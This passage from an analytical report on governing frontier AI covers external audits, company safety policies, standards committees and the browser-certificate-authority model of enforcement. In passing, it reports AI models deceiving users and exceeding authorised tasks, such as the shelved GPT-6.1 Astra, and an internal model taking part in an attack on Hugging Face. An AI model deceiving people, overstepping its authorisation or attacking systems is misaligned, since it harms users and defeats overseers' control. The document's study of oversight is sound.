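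The paper also warns that a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the company. An auditor might show that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled but never see a riskier model that the company uses internally. Six months after the paper, an unreleased internal model was among those that attacked Hugging Face. An audit confined to released products would not have covered that model.

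Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear how much an audit can establish. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
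| 2 (moderate) | Months | Parts of the model's internal workings, safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and any decision or process they choose | Very sophisticated deception or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

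The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when it appeared. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR's investigation at OpenAI is hard to assign to a level. OpenAI gave the investigators deep access, with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they stayed for only six days and could examine only a few weeks of activity.

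Developers like OpenAI can afford audits at the lower levels. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. But in the earlier example, a month's delay cost $250 million in sales, so holding a launch for a three-month audit could cost several hundred times as much as the audit itself. The paper proposes running audits continuously alongside development, which would avoid most of that cost and make audits easier to accept. However, an audit that never holds up a launch can affect the launch date only if someone with the power to change that date acts on the findings.

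The proposal is stronger on detecting breaches than on punishing them. It would let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, which would make it harder to hide a breach by keeping records closed. The "auditor of auditors" it recommends could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but would have no direct power over a developer that failed its audit. The paper relies on customers, insurers and governments to penalise developers that fail. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they know the work well but also have an interest in there being more of it.

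Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote the idea. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank that plans to run pilot audits and leave most auditing to others.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which Google let outsiders test a Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment. Google could not read the questions, and the evaluators could not copy the model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI ran unused questions from a standard safety test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and graded the answers itself. This setup removes a common excuse for refusing access, that testing would expose trade secrets,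 and prevents a company from training its model on the questions. But the pilot tested the method on a small, inexpensive model and did not examine how Google decides what to release. It was much narrower than the company-wide audit that the paper describes.

More audits may follow soon. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. The companies have until the end of January to put minimum internal standards for safety controls in place, so some auditors may be hired before those standards are ready. If these audits change a release, the White House will deserve part of the credit, since the dates came out of a meeting with its AI task force.

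### Safety policies under competition

Frontier developers also write their own safety policies, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Competition has loosened some of these policies. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

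The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind the capabilities of its models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment in its original form and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world might end up less safe. That could be true, but the compliance inequality would also predict the change, because a pause puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't join in.

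In the new policy, Anthropic promised to publish more about the risks of its models, through regular reports that outsiders would review in some circumstances. *Time* reported that METR's policy director had read a draft and found the change understandable but worrying. He could comment on the draft, but METR had no power to delay the policy.

Companies can also tighten their policies. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But a company that can tighten its rules without outside consent can also loosen them. Outside bodies could publicly object to any of these changes but could not block them.

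### The model OpenAI shelved

The clearest recent case of restraint came from inside a company. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

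This case meets most of the criteria for constraint. OpenAI had a dated plan, the plan changed, and the company went without a new flagship model while its revenue was barely growing. Outside evaluators may have seen the model, but the reports attribute the change to OpenAI's own tests rather than to a private governance body.

The case doesn't prove that developers can be trusted to restrain themselves. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so safety and profit may have favored the same decision. OpenAI had also had a very public security failure two months earlier, and another could have harmed it far more than a delay. Even so, the decision is a reason not to credit private governance whenever a developer behaves cautiously. Companies have their own reasons to hold a model back, and an evaluator working with them at the time may have had no influence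 on the decision.

### Influence that outsiders cannot see

Evaluators and developers can reasonably reply that much of an evaluator's influence may be invisible. Confidentiality agreements hide what evaluators recommend, and METR's private report to OpenAI quoted far more of the evidence than its public one. A safety team that wants more time can use an outside finding to persuade its managers without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Brundage and colleagues add that developers who expect an independent review may put better safeguards in place early.

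Outside evaluators have almost certainly had some influence on AI developers. Companies would be unlikely to keep giving them access, staff time and computing credits while ignoring everything they found. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as providing additional evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards, and people act on evidence even when whoever supplies it has no power over them.

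Hidden influence is more plausible for small decisions than for large ones. A company can adjust a filter or retrain a model for another week without outsiders noticing. Cancelling a flagship launch is much harder to hide, because hundreds of employees know the date, customers and investors are waiting, and reporters are asking questions. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision reached the press before the planned release date. If a private evaluator had forced a delay of that size, there is a fair chance that someone would have reported it by now, and the company might well have wanted credit for listening. The lack of such reports is therefore decent evidence that private evaluators have rarely, if ever, imposed a major delay, but much weaker evidence that they haven't brought about smaller changes.

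Developers could easily settle much of the uncertainty by listing in their system cards what each outside evaluator recommended, what the company had planned before receiving the advice, and what it did afterwards. Anthropic came close in 2025 when it published Apollo's advice against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4, but it did not say whether that advice had changed its plans.

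## Who writes AI standards, and whose interests do they serve?

Auditors need written requirements to judge whether a developer has complied. Few exist for frontier AI, so the people drafting them now have a chance to decide what developers will be held accountable for. They do most of this work in committees that outsiders rarely see.

### From proposal to publication

The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 came from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC whose members are national standards bodies. A proposal for a new standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and several of them must also promise to send experts. Those experts write a draft, and the national bodies comment on it until the committee thinks it has consensus. Every national body then has twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries support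 it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If the text still needs technical changes, the members vote once more before publication. The process often takes about three years.

A standards committee can declare consensus even when some participants still object. Mueller and Yoo describe a hypothetical committee in which civil society groups make up 15% of participants and most of them oppose a decision. If nearly all the other participants support the decision, and the committee has made a genuine effort to resolve the objections, it can still declare consensus. A rule requiring agreement within each group of participants would prevent this.

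People who want to take part in ISO's work usually have to join through their national body, which sets its own conditions. Consumer and civil society groups can apply to send representatives to a committee, but with limited voting rights. ISO does not pay the experts, so their employers generally cover their time and travel. Readers also have to buy the standards. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001 cost 199 Swiss francs in July 2025, which is trivial for a developer but may deter a small charity that wants to know what a certificate means.

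### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, and decide how much risk to accept. The company must assess its AI systems' risks and likely effects on people and society. It must consider 38 controls, such as recording where its data came from, and justify leaving any out. It also has to audit itself and have its managers review the results.

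The standard sets no level of danger above which a company must not release a model. Suppose a developer finds that its new model makes a certain kind of cyberattack easier. It rates the risk as moderate, its own criteria allow moderate risks, and the responsible executive approves the release. A second developer with stricter criteria finds the same problem in its own model and holds it back for two months. Both can keep their certificates, because the auditor checks whether each company has a suitable process and follows it.

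A certificate covers only the part of its business that a company submits for certification. Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate in November 2024 for a few named services, including Bedrock, through which it sells access to models. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for some of their AI products. Anthropic's certificate did not prevent the company from dropping its original pause commitment in February 2026, because the standard lets a company revise its policy.

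The certificate still has some value, because managers who must record why they accepted a risk may think harder before accepting it, and the record could later help an investigator or a court. But a developer can provide these benefits without delaying a launch.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, but decided against it. In a 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their purpose and in how they define risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO's management standards define it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a company's chance of missing its own targets.

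### Standards for the EU's AI Act

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only the essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write them. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company meeting the standard complies with the matching part of the law. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

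This presumption gives a private standard much more leverage than a certificate that only impresses customers. It raises B, the benefit of obeying in the compliance inequality, because it reduces a company's legal work and uncertainty. It also gives the standard government backing.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Their members are Europe's national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, missed its first deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two organisations decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They hoped to have the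 standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the Official Journal reference to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a management standard, but it follows the Act's requirements more closely. It covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. The other harmonised standards were still in development in late October.

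There are good reasons for the delay. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and notes that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice. But the delay is part of the reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Rules for uses such as hiring were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028. Companies therefore gained at least a year without these rules partly because a private committee was slow, even if nobody on it intended that.

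These standards also do little to constrain frontier developers' choices about models, because they cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those rules. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity.

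### Participation, procedure and results

The legitimacy of a standard can rest on who takes part in writing it, whether the procedure is fair, and whether the results are good. European AI standards do moderately well on participation and less well on procedure, and there is little evidence yet of good results.

The best available figure on participation comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts, which puts industry's share below half. The result deserves some caution because the Commission holds no official statistics on who takes part, and the committee's membership list does not show professional affiliations. An independent expert might also be a consultant with industry clients.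 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that complained to the ombudsman about the process, wanted consultants to name the clients they represent.

Civil society has some influence on the committee. A body representing small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management standards, and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps pay for such groups to participate. But the union confederation's grant averages €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including work unrelated to AI, while Mueller and Yoo report that a single new AI PhD can earn as much as $800,000 a year in the private sector.

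JTC 21 has procedural rules that many private bodies lack. Anyone with an interest can comment on each draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied to the ombudsman. They advise on the law but do not vote or write the standards. The Commission also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

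Outsiders cannot see the agendas or minutes of standards meetings, or lists of participants' employers, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal refers to it, so the public's right to read the law does not cover drafts and meeting papers. That may be correct, but people who read the finished standard may never learn which companies argued for it.

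The ombudsman decided the complaint on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration by the Commission and judged that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more open. Her decision does not settle whether the committee's private procedures are open enough for rules with this much legal weight.

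The decision to speed up drafting shows how the three grounds can conflict. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought a smaller drafting group and shorter procedures would weaken consensus, while supporters pointed out that the public enquiry would remain. A standard can't protect anyone until it is finished, so some loss of consensus may have been worth accepting. It is too early to judge whether the results are good, because companies have had less than two months to use the only standard with legal effect.

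### Capture and expertise

Capture means that a body comes to serve those it is meant to check. A company can capture a standards body without holding a majority of its seats. Mueller and Yoo note that large firms employ specialists who work only on standards. These specialists can read every proposal and submit many of their own, while a charity's representative may have time for only one or two. Technical complexity also helps companies, because other participants may not notice that an apparently neutral design choice favours the companies. A large company may want a demanding standard if smaller rivals would find it harder to afford.

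Companies are not the only ones who try to influence committees. Mueller and Yoo cite a *Wall Street Journal* report on a leadership election at 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks. One candidate was from Huawei, and representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to bring back proof that they had voted for the preferred candidate.

The evidence that industry has captured AI standards is suggestive but incomplete. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that a few large companies dominated the work, and the questionnaire does not rule this out, because counting participants is a poor way to tell who writes the text. An example of companies weakening a requirement over other participants' objections would be stronger evidence, but the minutes are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to find one if it existed.

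The Commission replies to critics that standards need industry expertise. Turning a law into technical requirements takes people who know how the systems work, and companies will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, companies that make AI systems could not take part.

This reply has some historical support. In the 1980s ISO designed a set of internet standards in advance, with many governments' backing. Engineers found them too complicated, and they lost to a rival set from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group that tested working software before approving anything. A safety standard that nobody has tried on a real model could fail in the same way, or give people false confidence.

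The need for expertise justifies including companies on standards committees, but not hiding which experts work for them. A committee could publish its members' affiliations and its minutes without losing any engineers, unless companies refused to take part under those conditions. The Commission also says that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, but that is as much a reason to change how Europe pays for standards as to keep the information secret.

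Chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and the companies that build products on their models also often want different things, and Mueller and Yoo think this makes it harder for one group to take over standard-setting. Their argument seems most persuasive for disclosure standards, since companies that build on a model want to know its flaws. It is weaker for release dates, because an earlier launch can bring revenue to all four groups and none of them has an obvious commercial reason to argue for delay.

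### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo make the most developed case for relying on private standards to govern AI. They accept that these standards are imperfect but argue that critics should compare them with government regulation as it actually works. They think standards do better on that comparison because competing approaches can develop side by side, people with technical knowledge take part, committees can adapt quickly, and the results can apply across borders.

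Private standard-setting should be compared with government rule-making, which is also open to capture. A study of the US Environmental Protection Agency found that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Laws can also become outdated quickly. The AI Act's first draft assumed that each AI system would have a specific use, and lawmakers had to rework it after ChatGPT's success.

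The European record challenges the claim that private bodies set standards faster than governments pass laws. Private experts produced the first standard supporting the AI Act, which took about 41 months from the Commission's request to its reference in the Official Journal. The Act itself took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal to publication. Mueller and Yoo could fairly answer that standards tied to a statute are a special case, because they have to satisfy lawyers as well as engineers, and that their own argument concerns voluntary standards, which can be written faster. But voluntary standards lack the legal force that gives companies a reason to follow the European ones.

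A more serious problem with the argument is that its best examples are standards that companies want to follow. Mueller and Yoo describe how Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range. A laptop maker that ignored Wi-Fi would have lost customers, whereas a developer that ignores a standard for testing models before release can launch its model sooner. Wi-Fi's success is therefore weak evidence about whether developers would follow a safety standard that costs them money.

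Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards, such as those against discrimination, impose costs without an immediate benefit, and they give three reasons why companies might comply anyway. The first is that governments may regulate if companies don't comply. This threat can work, but it has to be credible, and part of the case for private standards is that governments lack the expertise and resources to regulate AI well.

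Their second reason is liability. A company that follows a respected standard can cite its compliance in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. This gives companies an incentive to follow the standard, but also to keep it easy to meet, since a weak standard would still protect them if courts respected it.

The third reason concerns companies that leave a demanding committee for a lenient one. Mueller and Yoo expect the public to punish such companies if the groups left behind write a stricter standard. That would require underfunded groups to finish a credible standard without the companies' help, and enough people to notice the difference. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that even companies are unsure which to follow. With so many standards, few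 customers would notice that a developer had chosen a weaker one.

Mueller and Yoo make a good case that private committees should write much of the technical detail of AI governance, but they do not show that developers would follow a costly standard without outside pressure.

### Choices that committees have no mandate to make

Suppose an AI hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Statisticians can specify how to measure the gap and how many applications to test, but they can't determine from the data whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable, because that depends on how heavily unfairness should weigh against the cost of reducing it.

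Frontier developers face the same kind of choice with much higher stakes. A model might slightly raise the chance that an amateur could make a dangerous pathogen while helping thousands of medical researchers. Experts can estimate both effects and may disagree about the numbers. Even if they agreed, they would have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for faster research. How much a company should disclose about a model is also partly a question of values, since disclosure might help both the company's critics and its competitors.

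Writing standards for the AI Act involves "broader discretionary choices" about fundamental rights as well as technical matters, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer federation BEUC, recommends that EU law bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

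It would be hard to keep technical standard-setting strictly separate from political decisions. The AI Act requires companies to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system to an acceptable level but gives no figure, and the Commission wants standards clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the standards committee sets a threshold, it makes a political decision. If it lets each company set its own, the standard has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001.

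Mueller and Yoo think a committee with a wide enough membership can negotiate questions of value. Wide membership would help, since engineers may not see who bears a risk. But a charity or trade union on a committee does not represent the public the way an elected legislature does, and voters cannot remove it. Some of the missing authority comes from the Commission's approval and from the right of the European Parliament and member states to object to a standard. Yet the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that fits the law, so a judgment about acceptable risk could pass through as a technical detail.

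Under a better division of labour, elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable and committees would work out how to measure it. Some American proposals for licensing private verifiers take this approach. It would be difficult for frontier AI because many of the risks have no simple measure and a legislature might set a vague limit or none. But developers currently decide mostly for themselves how much risk from their models is acceptable, and they have less of a mandate to do so than any committee.

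## How do web browsers discipline certificate authorities, and could anyone do the same to AI developers?

Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, follow expensive rules that a private forum and a few software companies wrote. They obey because browser makers can take away their customers. Cybersecurity has no clearer example of how much power a private body gains by controlling something others need.

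### What a certificate authority sells

When someone logs in to a bank's website, the browser uses the bank's public key, a long number that the bank publishes, to set up an encrypted connection. An impostor could publish a different key and claim it belongs to the bank. To prevent this, a certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a web address, then signs a digital certificate that ties the address to a key. Some authorities charge for certificates, while the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues them for free.

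The browser still has to decide which authorities to trust. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each keep a list of trusted authorities called a root store. If a certificate does not trace back to an entry on the list (a "root"), the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the website. Few website owners would want such a certificate, so an authority that drops off the major lists has almost nothing left to sell them.

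A few lists of trusted certificate authorities cover most of the web. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) examined the 200 most common programs in a sample of web traffic and traced 77% of them to lists kept by Mozilla, Apple or Microsoft. Google set up its own list for Chrome in 2022.

One careless authority endangers every website, because it can issue a certificate for any address. In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and forged certificates for major websites, including Google's. The big browser makers all stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of one another.

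### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, an association founded in 2005. Its Baseline Requirements, which took effect in July 2012, include rules for checking applicants, protecting signing keys and cancelling faulty certificates. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, counted 55 authorities and 11 browser makers with a vote in 2023. A new rule needs support from two-thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers. Of the 192 ballots since 2013, 156 passed, usually with almost no opposition.

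Each browser maker decides for itself which certificate authorities to trust, and can demand more of them than the CA/Browser Forum does. In September 2019 Google proposed that the Forum cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months, to limit how long errors and stolen keys could do damage. All seven browser makers that took part voted in favour, but only 35% of the authorities did, and the proposal failed. Apple then announced that it would impose the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed.

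This is close to ideal evidence of constraint, because the authorities had voted against the change, arguing that it would burden their customers, and then had to accept it. The Forum has since gone further. *Reflections on 2025 and Areas of Focus for 2026* (Wilson, 2025) lists a reduction to 200 days among the coming changes to the Forum's requirements.

Browser makers consult certificate authorities about their policies. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026), Google received about 80 questions from more than 20 authorities on a draft of its latest policy, and changed parts of the draft in response. But the authorities had no vote on the policy. Even large authorities comply with such policies. DigiCert, for example, is moving its customers to two newer root certificates because, from September 2027, Google will accept no more than two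 active website roots from any authority.

### How browser makers find out about breaches

Authorities must pass regular outside audits, but these are not the strongest part of the system. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary audit reports give little insight into what the auditors tested. For audit periods starting from July 2027, Mozilla will require a more detailed report that describes each control, how auditors tested it and any failures. Browser makers had also planned to make auditors disclose how they choose samples. After an auditor objected at a CA/Browser Forum meeting that this was too complicated, the browser makers agreed to drop the requirement until they could define it better.

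Public logs do more to expose errors. After the DigiNotar attack, Google employees designed Certificate Transparency, a system of logs whose entries nobody can delete. Google and Apple require authorities to record certificates in these logs. A company can search them for certificates it never requested, and researchers can use free software to scan them for errors. Some authorities disliked the extra work but could not vote the requirement down, because browser makers had set it in their own policies.

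Grindal and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found errors in more than 12% of certificates issued in 2012 but only 0.02% of those issued in 2017. The logs and the threat of removal probably explain only part of the drop. Let's Encrypt, which began operating in 2015, automated the process of issuing certificates, and three large authorities with almost no errors had signed 80% of the certificates in the study.

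When something goes wrong, a certificate authority has to explain it on a public website where anyone can ask questions, and its report can include embarrassing admissions. In *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the authority of that name lists three requests from Google that it never answered, and admits that it twice promised to comply with a policy before missing the deadline. OpenAI, by contrast, could remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

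Serrano, Hadan and Camp's *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)* examined 379 incidents, nearly all from 2008 to early 2019. Software bugs caused 91 of them, and in another 69 the certificate authority had misunderstood a rule or not known about it. In 52 cases, almost 14%, the authority knew the rule and put its own business first, for example by backdating certificates to get around a ban on an outdated security method. Authorities themselves disclosed only 67 of the 379 incidents and only 5 of the 52 deliberate breaches, so a system that relied on self-reporting would have missed most of the deliberate ones.

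### Removing Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was the largest certificate authority in 2015, with over 30% of valid certificates. That year Google discovered that a Symantec brand had issued a certificate for google.com during a test. Google asked for better security but was still dissatisfied 18 months later. An investigation in 2017 found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was poor. Google put the number of improper certificates at more than 30,000, while Symantec admitted to 127.

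In July 2017 Google published a plan to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the stages, which ended in October 2018. Symantec could have rebuilt its systems while DigiCert issued certificates on its behalf, but it decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead.

Entrust was much smaller, but many banks depended on it. In early 2024 a Google engineer reported that more than 20,000 Entrust certificates lacked a required field. Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store will Affect the Internet* describes what happened next. Entrust refused to cancel the certificates or even stop issuing more, arguing that the omission harmed nobody and that replacing them would burden thousands of customers, and it complained about spending time on "matters driven solely by principle". On 18 March Google's representative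 posted a long list of criticisms and questions, and Entrust gave in about nine hours later.

On 27 June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. By April 2026, Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* listed two Entrust roots under Sectigo, a competitor.

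Entrust's chief executive told customers the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. He may have been right about the missing field. But if each authority could decide which rules mattered, browser makers would have to argue about the harm in every case, and authorities would always have a commercial reason to call a breach harmless.

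Google has since removed smaller authorities with less notice, as Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) and the Firmaprofesional report show.

| Authority | Google's decision | When trust ended | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | July 2017 | In stages, April to October 2018 | Improper certificates and poor oversight of partners |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | New certificates from 12 November 2024 | Repeated breaches and unmet promises |
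| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | 30 May 2025 | New certificates after 31 July 2025 | Repeated breaches and unmet promises |
| Firmaprofesional | 10 July 2026 | New certificates after 30 September 2026 | Using one root for websites and other services |

Firmaprofesional accepted the decision and now issues its website certificates through DigiCert. Browsers also remove roots for reasons other than punishment. Mozilla stops trusting website roots once their keys are more than 15 years old, according to its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

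In the recent cases, Google limited the disruption its punishments caused by rejecting only new certificates. Existing ones worked until they expired, so websites had time to find another supplier and Chrome users saw few warnings. A browser that suddenly blocked thousands of popular websites would lose users to its rivals.

### Where browser discipline falls short

Lesser breaches often go unpunished. An authority has to cancel a faulty certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on how serious the problem is. In *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, a former engineer at a certificate authority complains that authorities that miss the deadline usually face no consequence beyond having to file another incident report. Serrano and colleagues likewise found that browser makers did not penalise incorrect certificate fields severely unless an authority kept making the same mistake.

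Part of the difficulty is that browser makers have mostly relied on one drastic penalty. *Beyond Distrust* suggests milder ones, such as limiting an offender to short-lived certificates or stopping it from serving addresses that end in .com. These would be easier to impose and lift.

Still, authorities do not treat the deadlines as optional. After HARICA, another authority, broke its own certificate policy in 2026, CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* told customers to replace their certificates because the rules required cancellation within five days.

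Larger authorities also get more time before they are cut off. Symantec had about 15 months between Google's plan and the final cut-off. Firmaprofesional, which had 948 unexpired website certificates left in August 2026, got less than three months. *Beyond Distrust* suggests that some authorities may be "too big to fail". Symantec's removal is evidence against that, but removing Let's Encrypt would be much harder. It had issued 61% of the certificates that Grindal and colleagues found in a sample of websites in 2023.

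Browsers can also find it hard to drop a certificate authority when websites depend on it. In 2025 Mozilla considered keeping an ageing Chunghwa root certificate on its trusted list for longer because Taiwanese government websites relied on it. *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA* mentions a plan to issue about 12,000 replacement certificates.

Browser makers do not always act together. Ma and colleagues found that Microsoft kept trusting the Chinese authority CNNIC for more than two and a half years after Mozilla had fully removed it. But an authority that Chrome has stopped trusting gains little from being trusted by another browser, because website owners want a certificate that works for every visitor.

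Browser makers can also have a commercial interest in which authorities they trust. Google runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, which appears on Mozilla's April 2026 list, so Google can remove its competitors from Chrome. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers have no commercial reason to exclude an authority unfairly because they do not compete in the certificate market, but that is no longer a safe assumption and may never have been. The known removals do not look like attempts to win customers, since they followed public evidence of breaches and at least some of the business went to DigiCert. Still, competing authorities have to rely on Google's restraint and on public scrutiny to protect them from unfair removal.

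A browser maker can also use its power to reshape an industry. Firmaprofesional lost its place because of how it organised its services, and its report describes no forged certificate. Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that under Google's policy a root in Chrome's list cannot be used anywhere for other purposes, such as signing email or software. The policy may improve security, but the people who use those other services had no vote on it. Website owners and ordinary internet users have no vote in the Forum either.

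### Who could play the browser's part in AI?

A website that loses one certificate authority can switch to another without its visitors noticing. AI models are harder to replace, so a company that excluded a leading model would disappoint its own customers. Leading AI developers are also much larger than certificate authorities. Grindal and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole commercial certificate market was worth $160 million in 2023. Even if the true figure was ten times higher, OpenAI would take in that much in less than two weeks.

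**Cloud providers** have the most direct control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out data centres where developers train and run models, and they sell businesses access to those models. They could refuse to host a new model while continuing to run older ones, much as Chrome rejects only new certificates. Amazon has cut off a customer before. It stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts, and the site was offline for about a month.

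But a cloud provider cannot learn what a developer's safety tests found by measuring how much computing power the developer uses. The provider would need audit rights or an outside evaluator's report to detect most breaches, and it might be reluctant to act on them. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, and all three build models themselves. Suspending a developer could damage a provider's investment or look like an attack on a competitor. Google has a similar conflict over certificates, but they are a much smaller part of its business than AI. Developers can also spread their work across several clouds or build their own data centres. Nobody outside Google could use this method to stop Google from running its own models.

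**Chip suppliers** control something even harder to replace, as Nvidia's CUDA software showed. But a delivered chip keeps working whatever its owner does with it, so refusing a developer's next order might weaken its models a year later but would not stop a launch next week. Nvidia also normally can't see what its customers compute, and in 2025 it announced plans to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers have some alternatives, including chips from AMD, Amazon and Google. Chip suppliers do best on backing from a stronger power, since the US government already restricts exports of advanced chips and could attach safety conditions to them, though most of the leverage would then belong to the government.

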